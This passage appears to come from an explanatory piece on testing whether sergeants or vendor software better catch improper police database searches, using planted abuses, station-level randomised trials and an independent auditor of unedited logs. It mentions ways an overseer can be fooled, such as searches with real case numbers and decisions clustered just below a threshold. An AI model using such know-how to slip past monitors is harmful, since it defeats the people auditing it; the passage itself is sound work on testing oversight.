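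Both overseers would review the same planted searches, written by someone who works for neither the force nor the vendor. The plants should include abuses that each overseer is likely to miss, such as a search by a sergeant's friend and an improper search with a real case number. To reliably distinguish a 25% miss rate from a 30% one, the force would need about 1,250 plants for each overseer, over six times the number of real abuses in a year. That many would make abuse seem much more common than it is, so the force might have to settle for detecting larger differences. A couple of hundred plants would be plenty to distinguish the current sergeants' 70% from the software's 30%. The force would also stage abuses by the overseers themselves to estimate *p* for both.

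Silent running can't show how officers will adapt to the software or whether sergeants will check less carefully once they have its help. In the next stage, the force would randomly assign each station to be overseen for a year by sergeants, software, or software with an investigator. It should assign whole stations instead of individual searches, because an officer who discovers how to fool an overseer will probably tell colleagues. Comparing miss rates on similar plants at the start and end of the year would show whether either overseer had become easier to fool.

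An independent auditor would receive both overseers' logs, including every change to the software's settings and exceptions, as they are written, before the force or the vendor can edit them. The auditor would try to reconstruct a random sample of decisions, look for clusters just below the threshold, and compare the logs with complaints and other evidence from outside the system. Planted searches test only for tricks someone has already thought of, so the auditor should keep checking a small random share of searches after the trial, using people or a model other than the one the force bought.
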